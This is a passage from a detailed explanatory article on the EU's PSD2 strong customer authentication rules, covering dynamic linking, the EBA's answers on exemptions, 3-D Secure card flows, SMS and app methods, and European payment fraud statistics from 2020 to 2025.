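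NatWest's card readers use four digits of the payee's account number. If the last four digits of account numbers are spread evenly, a thief with 50 accounts that all end differently can match 0.5% of all payees. He is unlikely to succeed against any one customer, but malware on many computers can wait for a matching payment. Out of 10,000 transfers, it would find about 50 in which he could replace the payee without changing the code. Since point (d) voids the code on *any* change of payee, a bank that relied only on a code calculated from four digits would seem to break the rule. However, the EBA gave no minimum number of digits, so much depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

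None of this shows whether the account belongs to the person the payer intends to pay. That requires a separate check of the account holder's name.

### Results instead of methods

The EBA took the same approach to where the code is generated. An industry group working on mobile transfers asked whether the payer's phone had to compute the code when she authenticates before the system knows the final amount and payee. The EBA's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking* allows the PSP to generate the code elsewhere and link it to the payment at any stage before the payer's final authorisation. Even if she has already given her fingerprint, the PSP must still show her the final amount and payee before she agrees to the payment, and Article 5(2) still protects what she sees.

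The EBA's answers mean that the law does not require the code to be cryptographically bound to the amount and payee. A digital signature over the amount and the IBAN satisfies Article 5(1), but so does a random number linked to them in a well-kept database. If a dishonest employee changes the payee in the bank's database, the signature no longer matches the order, and any later check will expose the change. With a random number, the employee can change the record that the bank would check against, so both the payer's protection and the evidence in a dispute depend on the bank's internal controls.

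The Commission left the method open because, as it explains in the recitals, fraud methods change constantly and the rules should allow for new technical solutions. A law written in 2012 around card readers with a keypad would have been awkward within a few years, once most customers banked on their phones. But with an open method, somebody has to judge whether each solution achieves the result. Article 3 gives this task to auditors with expertise in IT security and payments, who must be operationally independent and must report on whether the PSP complies. Supervisors can ask for the whole report. The published answers help with interpretation but aren't binding in the way a judgment would be, and the Commission notes in its own answer that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively.

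A PSP can choose the technique, but it must protect the amount and the payee. Article 5 does not require it to make the code depend on any other fact about the payment. The code for €120 remains valid if the bookshop sends a different edition, or one volume instead of the set. The code also does not depend on the purpose of the payment.

Details in the payment order other than the amount and payee can also decide who benefits. Suppose a payer owes €120 in tax and transfers it to the tax office with her tax number in the reference line. Malware replaces her number with another taxpayer's. The amount and payee are still right, and the bank executes the order correctly. The tax office credits the €120 to the other taxpayer, and the payer still owes the money.

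## When one approval covers several payments, or none is needed

The €120 payment to the bookshop has a known amount, a single payee and a payer who is there to approve it. Many ordinary payments lack one of these. A car hire firm doesn't know the final bill when the customer books, a company pays 2,000 salaries at once, and an electricity supplier charges customers when they aren't there to approve the payment. And few people would want to take out their phone to approve a €2 payment for a song.

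The technical standards invalidate a code if the amount changes by even one cent, but they also let several kinds of payment through without a new code. PSD2 required some of these exceptions. It directed the EBA to draft exemptions that let a PSP skip SCA, based on the level of risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, and the channel. Other payments fall outside the SCA requirement because the payer does not initiate them.

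### Amounts that are not final

Suppose the payer hires a car online, and the hire firm wants €300 blocked on her card in case she returns the car with an empty tank. Article 75 of PSD2 lets her bank block the money only if she has consented to that exact amount. The bank must release the money without undue delay once it knows the actual amount of the payment, and at the latest immediately after it receives the payment order.

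When a customer agrees to have €300 blocked on her card, Article 5(3)(a) of the technical standards ties the authentication code to that amount. If she ends up owing €230, her bank pays €230 using the code for €300. The code works more like a limit than an agreement to a price, so it would not stop a dishonest firm from charging her €290 instead.

The article contains no rule for a final bill of €340. The customer never agreed to the extra €40, so the firm presumably needs a second approval, or a separate agreement that lets it charge her card later. PSD2 also doesn't cap the amount that can be blocked. The legislators only asked the Commission to consider a cap in a report due by January 2021.

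### Two thousand salaries, one code

A company that pays salaries sends its bank a file with all the transfers and approves them together. Article 5(3)(b) requires a code specific to the total amount and to "the specified payees". The Central Bank of Malta asked whether this meant every account number in the file, since a file might contain thousands. The EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* confirms that it does. If anyone changes, adds or deletes a single IBAN, the code must become invalid.

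This is less demanding than it sounds, because a hash can stand in for the whole list. One way to do it is to compute

h = H(n₁, n₂, …, n₂₀₀₀)

from the account numbers, and then

t = MAC(k, A, h, r)

where A is the total and r is the bank's fresh number. The value h is as short for 2,000 payees as for two, and any change to an account number makes t invalid.

Article 5(3)(b) does not require the code to cover each individual amount, which leaves a gap. Suppose the salaries add up to €6 million, and a dishonest employee with access to the file raises his own from €3,000 to €30,000 and takes €27 from each of 1,000 colleagues. The total and the IBANs stay the same, so a code that covers only what the article lists remains valid. A bank can prevent this by including each amount in the hash, and a sensible one probably does.

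Another submitter asked how a payer could be "made aware" of every payee in a large batch, as Article 5(1)(a) seems to require. Under the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer only needs to be able to check the list of payees.

So the code has to cover all 2,000 payees, but nobody has to look at them. This is realistic, because many people in the experiments described earlier missed a change to a single account number, and hardly anyone will compare 2,000. But the company then needs another way to catch a false IBAN that is already in the file, such as checking changes to its staff records.

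### Approving the payee once

The payer can also put the bookshop on a list of trusted payees that her bank keeps. Under Article 13, she has to pass SCA to create or change the list, and her bank may then skip SCA for any payment to a payee on it. The article does not limit the amount or number of these payments. Someone who takes over her banking session could therefore send the bookshop €12,000 without SCA. This would inconvenience her, but the payment alone would not make the attacker any money.

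A thief does much better if he gets his own account onto the list. She must pass SCA to add it, but PSD2 does not require the bank to tie her approval to that account, just as it does not for a new mobile number. Malware could show her the bookshop's name while submitting the thief's account number. The bank must still monitor later payments for fraud, and it can choose to tie her approval to the account being added. It seems odd that the law protects a single €120 transfer better than a list entry that allows transfers of any size.

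Article 14 is narrower, covering only a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as a standing order of €15 a month to a book club. The payer authenticates when she sets up the series, and the bank may skip SCA for the later payments. If the price rises to €16, she has to authenticate again. The article does not require an end date or a maximum number of payments, so one approval can cover €900 over five years.

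### Payments the merchant starts

Many bills vary from month to month, and the merchant often starts the payment. PSD2 requires SCA when the *payer* initiates an electronic payment, so the requirement does not apply to direct debits, where the payee collects money from the payer's account. An unnamed submitter argued to the EBA that a charge to a stored card can work the same way. The payer may be asleep when her electricity supplier charges her, so she cannot authenticate. The submitter also claimed that fraud on such payments was minimal, but gave no figures.

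The EBA's *Applicability of SCA to ‘card payments initiated by the payee only’*, an answer written by Commission staff, presumes that the payer initiates a card payment through the payee and that SCA applies. But a payment counts as a merchant-initiated transaction, which does not require SCA, if the payer has given the merchant permission to charge her card under an agreement for goods or services and no specific action of hers triggers the charge. If she gives that permission remotely, she must pass SCA when she gives it.

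Whether a payment is merchant-initiated depends mainly on who triggers it. Suppose the bookshop has stored her card. When she picks a book and clicks "buy", she triggers the payment, and SCA applies unless the PSP can use an exemption. If the shop instead chooses a crime novel for her each month, posts it and charges her card, the payment is merchant-initiated.

The European Payment Institutions Federation, an industry association, asked about payments with varying amounts or irregular dates, such as weekly car-sharing bills based on use and automatic top-ups when a prepaid phone's balance falls below a threshold. According to the EBA's *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amount*, payments under a standing agreement can qualify on the same conditions, which do not require a fixed amount or a regular date.

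The federation's last example was an agreement that lets a merchant debit the customer whenever she makes a purchase. The reply does not assess each example separately, and this one looks doubtful because the purchase could be the kind of action that triggers a payment.

Later payments count as initiated by the payee alone only if the payer has given the merchant, as payee, permission to collect the money. Agreeing to receive goods and bills is not enough. If she gives the permission to her own payment service provider (PSP) instead, the payments do not qualify, as the EBA's *Subsequent instances of a recurring card payment transaction* explains in reply to a question about instalments. Her PSP then needs an exemption, such as Article 14, to skip SCA.

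The permission is broader than anything else described so far. Giving it is not a payment, so the dynamic linking duty does not apply unless she also pays something on the spot. The published answers don't require a maximum amount, a maximum number of charges or an end date. She can authenticate once, with a code that covers no amount at all, and the merchant can then charge her different sums for years. (This also makes it an obvious route for an AI agent that buys things while the payer is away.)

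These answers aren't binding, so they are a weak legal basis for something so broad. The law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes "clearer treatment of merchant-initiated transactions" in the coming regulation.

### A refund in place of an exact amount

When a payer authorises a payment without specifying the exact amount, PSD2 partly makes up for this with a right to a refund. Suppose her electricity supplier usually charges her about €60 a month and one month charges €400. She authorised the supplier to charge her, so she can't call the payment unauthorised. But under Article 76 she can get her money back if her authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected.

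She has eight weeks from the debit to ask for a refund. Her PSP then has ten business days to refund the full €400, not just the excess, or to explain why it refuses and where she can complain. If the PSP asks, she has to prove that both conditions hold.

The amount she could reasonably have expected depends on her previous spending, her contract with the PSP and the circumstances. After a freezing January in a house with electric heating, €400 might be reasonable. She can't cite the exchange rate as grounds for a refund if her PSP used the agreed reference rate. The contract can also exclude refunds for payments she consented to directly with her PSP, provided that, where applicable, she received information about the payment at least four weeks before it was due.

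For euro direct debits, the right is unconditional. The approval requirements are also lighter. The EBA first held that a payer who sets up a direct debit online must pass SCA. German businesses feared this would harm a popular way of paying, and BaFin, the German financial supervisor, declared SCA unnecessary. PayTechLaw's *EBA clarification* reports that the EBA then reached the same conclusion in reply to a question from BaFin.

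This is a reasonable trade, because a customer who can reverse any direct debit within eight weeks has less need for a code that prevents a wrong one. But she has to notice the charge in time, and someone who approves payments without reading them may not read her statements either. If she never authorised the payment, she has up to 13 months to report it.

### Seven payments of €28

In the remaining cases, the payer starts an ordinary payment and the PSP skips SCA because the risk is low. Some of these exemptions cover situations where a thief would gain little. A PSP may skip SCA when a customer moves money between her own accounts at the same PSP, or pays a fare or a parking fee at an unattended machine. It may also let her view her balance and the last 90 days of payments without SCA, unless it is her first time or more than 180 days have passed since she last authenticated to see them.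 Companies can use dedicated payment systems without SCA if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure as PSD2 requires.

Article 16 exempts remote payments of up to €30 from strong customer authentication. To stop a thief from making an unlimited number of them, it also requires that the payer's previous remote payments since she last authenticated either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale* confirms that a PSP can apply one of these limits and ignore the other.

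The choice makes a difference. Suppose the payer has just authenticated and then buys seven e-books in a row, each for €28. (The table assumes that a payment with SCA sets the running total back to zero.)

| Payment | Previous total | Amount test | Previous payments | Counting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | No SCA | 0 | No SCA |
| 2 | €28 | No SCA | 1 | No SCA |
| 3 | €56 | No SCA | 2 | No SCA |
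| 4 | €84 | No SCA | 3 | No SCA |
| 5 | €112 | SCA | 4 | No SCA |
| 6 | €0 | No SCA | 5 | No SCA |
| 7 | €28 | No SCA | 6 | SCA |

Both tests cover only the payments before the one she is making. With the amount test, €112 has left her account by the time she has to authenticate. The most that can leave before then is €130, if she has spent exactly €100 and then pays €30. With the counting test, the maximum is €180, from six payments of €30.

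For very small payments, the counting test is the stricter one. It requires SCA at the seventh €1 song, while the amount test allows 101 songs first. (The EBA's answer also speaks of "less than five" earlier payments, which would bring SCA forward to the sixth e-book, but the wording of Article 16 is "does not exceed five".)

If a PSP chooses between the tests payment by payment, it has to check both limits and require SCA as soon as the payer reaches either, according to the EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption*. For the e-books, it has to require SCA at the fifth payment. It may also ask for SCA earlier if it suspects fraud.

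Under the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, relatives who may use an account do not get their own low-value allowances, because the limits apply to the account holder. But the PSP counts separately for each payment instrument, so a thief who steals the details of two cards gets two allowances.

Contactless payments in shops work the same way, with higher limits of €50 per payment and either €150 or five payments in total.

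### Less fraud, fewer approvals

The €120 set of books costs too much to qualify for the exemption in Article 16. Under Article 18, the PSP can still skip SCA if it analyses the risk of the payment and the PSP's fraud rate does not exceed the limit set in the annex to the technical standards.

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate, remote transfers |
|---|---|---|
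| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The PSP calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of the same type. It includes payments made with SCA and those made under most of the exemptions. It also has to count fraud even if it recovered the money.

Suppose a PSP handles €200 million of remote card payments in 90 days, of which €200,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.10%, so it may exempt card payments of up to €100. A €95 order from the bookshop can go through without SCA, but the PSP would have to cut fraud to €120,000 before it could exempt the €120 order.

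The industry disagreed about whether a PSP could calculate a separate fraud rate for each range of amounts. One submitter objected that a single rate would make it much harder to exempt larger payments. The EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* nevertheless requires one rate for all card payments and another for all transfers. A PSP with a lot of fraud on €40 payments therefore can't exempt €400 payments, even if it has hardly any fraud on those.

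A single rate can also hide a problem. Suppose a PSP exempts payments that make up 20% of the value, with a fraud rate of 0.3%, and the other 80% has a rate of 0.05%. The overall rate is

0.2 × 0.3% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.10%

and the PSP keeps its exemption up to €100, although fraud on the exempted payments is more than twice the 0.13% in the table. Supervisors can find this out, because Article 21 requires PSPs to record the fraud rate for each exemption separately. (Figures on fraud with and without SCA come later.)

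A payment service provider with a low fraud rate still can't exempt every payment from authentication. It has to give each one a risk score in real time, based among other things on the payer's past spending. It can't use the exemption if it finds unusual spending, an unusual device, malware, a known type of fraud, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. If a customer who has never bought more than a paperback orders ten sets of books from another continent, her bank should ask her to authenticate.

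A PSP can lose the exemption if fraud rises. Suppose its fraud rate for card payments is 0.05%, within the 0.06% limit for exempting payments of up to €250. The next quarter, it rises to 0.08%. The PSP must immediately report this to its supervisor and describe how it will bring the rate down, but it can keep using the exemption for now. If the rate is 0.07% in the following quarter, the PSP has exceeded the limit for two consecutive quarters and must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It can still exempt smaller payments because the rate is below their limit of 0.13%. Once the rate has been 0.06% or less for one quarter, the PSP can resume exempting the larger payments after notifying the supervisor and providing evidence of the lower rate.

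All of this depends on the PSP measuring its own fraud honestly, so the European Commission requires a yearly audit of the method, the risk model and the reported rates. An outside auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that.

PSPs also have a financial reason to be careful. Under PSD2, if the payer's PSP does not require SCA and the payment is unauthorised, the payer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. With SCA, she could have to bear up to €50 of the loss if her card was stolen, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. A merchant or merchant's PSP that fails to accept SCA must compensate the payer's PSP.

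## Putting the rule into practice from 2019

The technical standards specify what an authentication code must achieve, but not how a PSP should get one from a payer at a web shop's checkout. For bank transfers this was fairly easy, because the payer is already on her own bank's website or app. But a card payment starts on the website of a shop that may have no dealings with her bank. The industry usually solves this with EMV 3-D Secure 2, a protocol that lets the shop's side and the issuer exchange messages before the payment. EMVCo, which the large card networks own, publishes the protocol.

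An older version of 3-D Secure had existed for almost two decades, but merchants could choose whether to use it. They didn't have to justify skipping it, according to the *Annual Report 2020* (2021) of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, a French body under the governor of the Banque de France. Under PSD2, a merchant can request an exemption, but the issuer decides whether to grant it.

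### A card payment, message by message

Suppose the payer types her card number into the bookshop's checkout page. Software working for the shop creates a request containing the card number, the amount and currency, and the shop's name and identification number. It adds details that help the issuer judge the risk, such as the delivery address, the age of her account with the shop, and her browser's language and IP address. The request goes to the card network's directory server, which identifies the card's issuer and forwards the request to the issuer's access control server.

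The issuer now decides whether to ask the payer to authenticate. If it accepts an exemption, it responds immediately and the payer notices nothing, which the industry calls a frictionless payment. In May 2021, about 60% of transactions in France went through without authentication and with the issuer's agreement, according to the Observatory.

If the issuer wants SCA, it starts a "challenge". The shop's page opens a window showing the issuer's content, or the issuer sends a notification to its app on her phone. Either way, she should see €120 and the bookshop's name before she approves. Both details come from the shop's request, so only she can tell whether they match the checkout page.

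After she approves, the issuer creates a short cryptographic code, called an authentication value, and returns it to the shop with an indicator of the authentication result. EMVCo leaves the formula to each card network. The calculation can include the amount and the shop, or the issuer can store them with the value. Either method can satisfy Article 5, since the EBA lets PSPs make the link in their own records.

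The shop then sends its payment request through the acquirer and the network, with the authentication value attached. Before any money moves, the issuer checks that the value is genuine and unused, and that the card, amount and shop match those in the authentication. Without this comparison, the shop could collect €1,200 after the payer had approved €120. The comparison takes some care because the payment request reaches a different server from the one that authenticated the payer, and the two have to share their records.

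### Values that no payer approved

In a frictionless payment, the issuer can return a valid authentication value without asking the payer to approve the payment. The value then shows only that the issuer accepted the risk. Lyra, a French payment gateway, lists successful strong authentication and successful frictionless authentication as separate outcomes in its guide for merchants.

Once most purchases depended on the issuers' servers, a failure at one bank could stop its customers from buying anything online. The Observatory recommends that if an issuer's server doesn't answer in time, the card network should create the authentication value in its place, whatever the amount or the risk score. The network must mark the value so the issuer knows what happened and can decide whether to take the risk. Nobody has asked the payer to authenticate in this case, so software that checked the value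 but ignored the mark would wrongly treat her as authenticated.

When a bank's app is down, the bank may also use a texted code alone. The card networks then treat the payment as strongly authenticated when deciding who bears a loss, but the bank reports it as unauthenticated in its statistics.

### When the final amount differs

The bookshop may send the set in two parcels and charge for each when it ships, say €80 and €40. The Observatory's instructions for French merchants cover this and two other common cases.

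| Purchase | Amount the payer authenticates | What the shop sends later |
|---|---|---|
| Order shipped in parts | The whole basket | The price of each part, with proof of the first authentication |
| Booking with a known maximum price | The maximum | The final price, with the same proof |
| Booking or subscription with an unknown amount | €0 | Each charge, with the same proof |

In the first two cases, as with the money blocked for a hire car, the final amount may be lower than what the payer approved but not higher. If the shop adds €15 for express delivery, the issuer should ask for a new authentication, unless an exemption applies. The issuer also has to add up the parts of a split order. Otherwise, the shop could charge €120 for each parcel.

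A value for €0 sets no such limit. The Observatory requires the agreement behind the later charges to state the amount, the number of payments, their frequency and the period of validity. This is more than the EBA asks for in its answers on merchant-initiated transactions. But the agreement is between the shop and the payer. If the later payment requests carry only proof of the first authentication, the issuer can't check a charge against the agreed terms, and a breach is discovered only if the payer complains.

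### Text messages after 2019

In an opinion of June 2019, the EBA set out which elements count towards SCA. A code sent by text message counts as evidence of possession, because it shows that the payer has the phone with the registered number. The details printed on a card count as neither knowledge nor possession. Many banks had been approving online card payments with card details and a texted code, so under the opinion they had only one valid element. French banks moved most customers to an app. For others, they added a password to the texted code, a method the Observatory calls "strengthened SMS".

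The texted code remained open to theft. Thieves can take over the customer's number at a phone shop, and they can also intercept messages inside the phone networks. Operators route calls and messages to each other with a set of protocols called SS7, which does little to verify requests from anyone with access. A thief with access can tell the customer's operator that her phone has moved to another network, and her messages then go to him. In January 2017 thieves did this to some customers of O2-Telefónica in Germany. They had already phished the customers' bank passwords, and they used the diverted codes to make transfers.

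Article 5(2) requires PSPs to protect payment details, so it was unclear whether banks could still send them by text message. Question 2018_4414 raised this with the EBA and noted that the SMS standard does not protect a message's confidentiality, authenticity or integrity. The EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* requires the issuer to take all necessary measures to protect any authentication code or payment details in a text message. If the message contains neither, Article 5(2) does not apply to it.

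In OneSpan's *SMS OTP Does Not Meet PSD2 Dynamic Linking Requirements, According to EBA*, the questioner treated the EBA's answer as a ban. OneSpan sells authentication products, and the title goes further than the answer, which prohibits nothing outright. But the objection to SMS is reasonable, because an issuer can't encrypt an ordinary text message and the EBA did not say which measures would be enough.

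A text message can contain a code without containing "the authentication code" in the EBA's sense. The digits can serve only as evidence that the payer has her phone, while the bank's server creates the authentication code afterwards. So a bank can avoid the difficulty by texting only the digits and leaving out €120 and the bookshop. The payer then sees the payment details only on the issuer's page in her browser and can no longer check them on a second screen, which is what made text messages useful.

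### Bank apps and device wallets

A bank's app avoids the phone network's weaknesses. The issuer sends the payment details over an encrypted connection, the app displays them, and the payer approves with a fingerprint or a PIN. The phone can then sign the details with a key that never leaves it. Diverting the payer's text messages doesn't help an attacker unless the bank lets customers set up the app with a texted code. The phone provides a second screen only if the payer shops on another device.

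A device wallet, such as Apple Pay or Google Pay, involves another company. The payer adds her card once, and the phone stores a substitute card number and a key. When she buys something online, the wallet shows her the payment, she approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone produces a cryptographic value for her bank to check. The bank controls neither the screen nor the fingerprint reader. The details covered by the value depend on the wallet and the card network, and at a shop counter it may cover only the amount.

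| Method | What ties the approval to the payment | Who controls the display | What shares a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | The issuer's records | The issuer writes the text, and the phone network delivers it | Order and code, if she shops on her phone |
| Bank app | A signature or similar value, or the issuer's records | The issuer, through its app | Order, display and key, if she shops on her phone |
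| Device wallet | A value from the phone, with contents that vary | The wallet provider | Display, key and fingerprint check, and often the order too |

Adding a card to a mobile wallet has been a weak point. A thief who has the card details and tricks the payer into giving him one code can add her card to his own phone, then approve every payment with his own fingerprint. A later report from the same French body, the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), says that the fraud rate on mobile payments fell by 43% in 2025. It attributes the fall to the systematic use of SCA when customers add a card, which followed reminders from the EBA and the Observatory. Improving how a phone signs each payment would not have helped much while thieves could register their own phones.

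### A payment screen in the browser

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys. A website sends the payer's device a random challenge, and the device signs it with a key that she unlocks with her fingerprint. The method is hard to phish because the key works only for the web address it belongs to. But its designers had logins in mind. In *Secure Payment Confirmation*, slides from the Swiss security firm cnlab, Verbücheln (2025) objects that the payer doesn't know in detail what she is confirming, and that a thief could pass off a payment confirmation as a login or the reverse.

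A bank could put the payment details inside the challenge, but each bank would need its own format, and WebAuthn does not make the browser show them to anybody. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, wants to solve this with a payment screen that belongs to the browser. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes the steps for a card payment:

1. The bookshop asks the issuer for a fresh challenge and a list of the keys that the payer has registered.
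2. The shop's page passes these to the browser, along with the amount and the payee.
3. The browser shows the payment in its own window.
4. The payer agrees and uses her fingerprint, and her device signs the challenge together with the payment details.
5. The shop forwards the signature to the issuer, which checks it and the details before it approves the payment.

Few other schemes record so carefully what appeared on the payer's screen. The signed details include the total with its currency, the payee's name or web address or both, and a description of the card. They also include the address of the site she was visiting, which the browser fills in itself. The payee and the total come from the shop's page. If the browser can't load the card's picture, it leaves the picture's address blank in the signed data so that the issuer can tell she didn't see it.

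A dishonest shop can't skip or change the browser's window, and neither can someone who has planted malicious code in an honest shop's website. The browser is therefore a trusted display even when the shop can't be trusted, but not when malware has taken over the browser itself, because the same software then shows the payment and prepares it for signing. The signed data also identifies the payee only by a name or web address, so the issuer has no account number to compare.

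Many passkeys synchronise across all of a person's devices, so some regulators may not accept them as proof that the person possesses a particular phone. The W3C has therefore added a second key, which the browser ties to one device and, where possible, stores in special hardware. This key also signs the payment.

The specification became a Candidate Recommendation in June 2023, the stage at which developers should build and test it (W3C, 2023). It was still at that stage in July 2026. To advance, it needs two independent implementations that work with each other's systems. Its text still calls two of the browser's internal checks "as-yet undefined". The sample code for shops includes a fallback for browsers that don't support it.

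There is little evidence on how well it works for payers. Stripe, a payment company, compared it with one-time codes in an early pilot. Preliminary results showed an 8% increase in completed purchases and authentication about three times as fast. Stripe earns money when purchases go through. A pilot of this kind measures convenience, not whether payers noticed a wrong amount or payee in the browser's window.

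### Three deadlines for one law

The technical standards applied from 14 September 2019, but much of the online card business wasn't ready. In June, an EBA opinion had already allowed national supervisors to delay enforcement as an exception, and in October the EBA set 31 December 2020 as the end of this period. *European supervisor sets new deadline for strong customer authentication*, a blog post from that month, notes that most of the industry had wanted 18 months and got about 15. The duty to comply remained in force throughout, but supervisors didn't act against firms that were still preparing.

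Some countries then phased SCA in further. Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2021* describes authorities that required SCA for ever smaller amounts or applied the exemptions flexibly in early 2021. France used the "soft decline", a refusal after which the merchant can resubmit the payment through 3-D Secure. From October 2020 French issuers soft-declined non-compliant payments above €2,000. The threshold fell to €1,000 in January 2021 and then monthly to €500, €250 and €100. From mid-May issuers soft-declined non-compliant payments of any amount. They gave hotels, transport firms and event organisers more time because the pandemic had hit them hard.

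The United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the EU but enforced it later. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, first postponed enforcement for online card payments until March 2021, then postponed it twice more, finally to 14 March 2022.

The gradual approach seems to have worked. In the median country, issuers classed 60% of online card payments as non-compliant at the end of 2020 and 11% in April 2021, according to the EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021). The average across countries in April was 19%, because a few lagged far behind. The EBA gives two headline figures for the share of payments that complied, 89% in the report's summary and 87% in the press release, EBA (2021).

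### How often payers have to approve, and how often it fails

In April 2021, issuers requested SCA for 29% of online card payments on average and applied exemptions to 35%. Another 19% were non-compliant, and the remaining 17% or so fell outside the rule. Acquirers reported SCA for 51% of payments. The EBA warns that some PSPs misunderstood what to report and that some countries surveyed only a sample of firms, so neither SCA figure is precise. But both show that, even after enforcement began, a large share of payers bought things online without approving the amount and the payee.

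The EBA's report doesn't give the number of payers who failed or gave up, but the Observatory monitored failures in France. In September 2020, the failure rate for SCA was more than ten percentage points higher than for the old texted code. By mid-2021 the gap had settled at about three points. The Observatory attributes the improvement to customers getting used to the apps, and the remaining gap to the apps' need for a stable internet connection and up-to-date software. From February 2021, the newer version of 3-D Secure also had fewer failures than the old one, but this was partly because it let through more exempt payments, almost all of which succeed.

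Industry figures are higher, and all of them come from firms or associations with a stake in the matter.

| Source | Interest | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CMSPI, June 2021 | Consultancy that works only for merchants | 25% of transactions fail in Europe, down from 35% in August 2020 |
| Electronic Money Association, first half of 2021 | Industry body | About 22% of browser payments and up to 53% of in-app payments fail when the issuer asks for SCA |
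| A payment company, October 2024 | Uses its own transaction data | 82% of 3-D Secure attempts succeed in Europe, 61% in North America |
| Forter, 2026 | Sells fraud prevention to merchants | One in six genuine customers in Europe fails or gives up |

The first row comes from The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment June 2021 analysis* (2021), which gives failure rates of 38% for Belgium and 33% for Germany. The second comes from EMA (2022), which cites data from one card network but does not make clear whether the percentages refer to all card payments or only to those that the issuer had sent back for SCA. The third comes from The Paypers' *3-D Secure findings highlight missed opportunities for online merchants*, and the fourth from Forter's *PSD2* (2026).

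These sources count different things. A failed attempt may come from a thief, whom the rule is meant to stop, or from a customer who tried again a minute later and succeeded. CMSPI's estimate that €76 billion of sales a year were "at risk" is therefore best read as an upper limit on what merchants lost. Forter's figure is more useful because it counts only genuine customers, but Forter profits if merchants believe that SCA drives customers away. Still, the two most recent figures are close, and a failure rate of about one in six would be a real drawback. On the other hand, EBA (2022) found that fraud was five times as common, by number of remote card payments, without SCA as with it.

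Some of the friction comes from authentication steps unrelated to dynamic linking. In October 2025 the Czech firm ZNPay complained to the EBA about how some banks treated customers who checked their balance through an outside app and then wanted to pay from it. The banks made them authenticate once for the balance, again to log in to the bank's own app, and a third time for the payment. Only the third authentication covers an amount and a payee. The EBA rejected the question in May 2026 because it had already dealt with repeated authentication in an earlier opinion.

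### Customers without a smartphone

The move to apps was hardest on customers who had no smartphone, had one too old to run the bank's app, or couldn't use one because of a disability. French banks dealt with most other customers first. According to the Observatory, they began to switch people who couldn't use the app to other methods only in the second quarter of 2021, when issuers were already declining payments of a few hundred euros. In April 2021, 82% of payment users in the EU had enrolled in a method that met the rule. The EBA believes many of the rest had not bought anything online in the previous year, but it didn't report how many had tried and failed to enrol.

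The usual alternatives are a password sent by text message or automated voice call, or a small device from the bank. One person who asked the European Banking Authority about texted codes defended them as an option for cardholders whose phones have no fingerprint reader or similar sensor. That use makes texted codes harder to abolish, even though they are weak. A voice call can reach a landline. A separate device needs neither a phone nor a mobile signal, and it has its own screen to show the payer the amount and the payee. Customers who cannot use the apps may therefore be better protected than everybody else, if their bank still offers such a device.

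PSD2 doesn't expressly require banks to offer an alternative. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a successor to PSD2 would forbid payment service providers from making strong customer authentication depend on a single method or on owning a smartphone.

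## What European fraud figures showed, 2020 to 2025

European authorities credit SCA with reducing payment fraud. Their figures support this fairly well for online card payments but only weakly for bank transfers. No published figure measures the effect of dynamic linking by itself.

### Where the figures come from

PSD2 requires PSPs to report fraud to their national authorities, which pass combined figures on to the EBA and the ECB. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) has the latest full results, covering the six half-years from January 2022 to December 2024. It includes the EU countries, Iceland and Norway, which make up the European Economic Area (EEA) except for Liechtenstein. Some countries had reported since 2019, but full coverage only began in 2022. Most of Europe already enforced SCA for online card payments by then, so the series has no baseline from before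 enforcement.

Some PSPs report incomplete or wrongly classified figures, and the corrections can be large. EBA (2024) put total fraud in 2022 at €4.3 billion, but EBA (2025) put it at €3.4 billion. The difference is bigger than any annual change in the series, and the two authorities warn readers not to compare figures from different editions.

A fraud rate is the fraudulent share of all payments of one type. A rate of 0.031% means that fraud accounts for 3.1 cents of every €100 paid (ECB, 2024). Rates by value and by number of payments can differ a lot, because one fraudulent transfer of €10,000 has the same value as a thousand fraudulent card payments of €10.

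### Cards and transfers

According to the EBA's latest figures, fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion the year before and €3.4 billion in 2022. These totals cover transfers, card payments, direct debits, cash withdrawals and e-money (money held in prepaid electronic accounts). Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

That rate is rounded to one digit, so it could have risen from 0.0015% to 0.0024% and still look stable. Transfers also dominate the average, because companies use them to move very large sums. In France they make up 89% of the value of cashless payments but only 18% of the number, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement. The overall rate is therefore far below the rate for cards, so cards and transfers are better considered separately.

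| 2024 | Transfers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Change from 2023 | +24% | +4% |
| Fraudulent payments | 1.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Average fraudulent payment | €2,155 | €76 |
| Fraud rate by value | 0.001% | 0.033% |
| Fraud rate by number | 0.002% | 0.015% |

Card fraud is common, but it usually involves less money per case than transfer fraud, which is rare. In 2024 the fraud rate fell slightly for cards and rose for transfers, though both changes are too small to show clearly in rounded figures. Most transfer fraud by value now involves tricking the payer into sending the money, which SCA was not designed to prevent.

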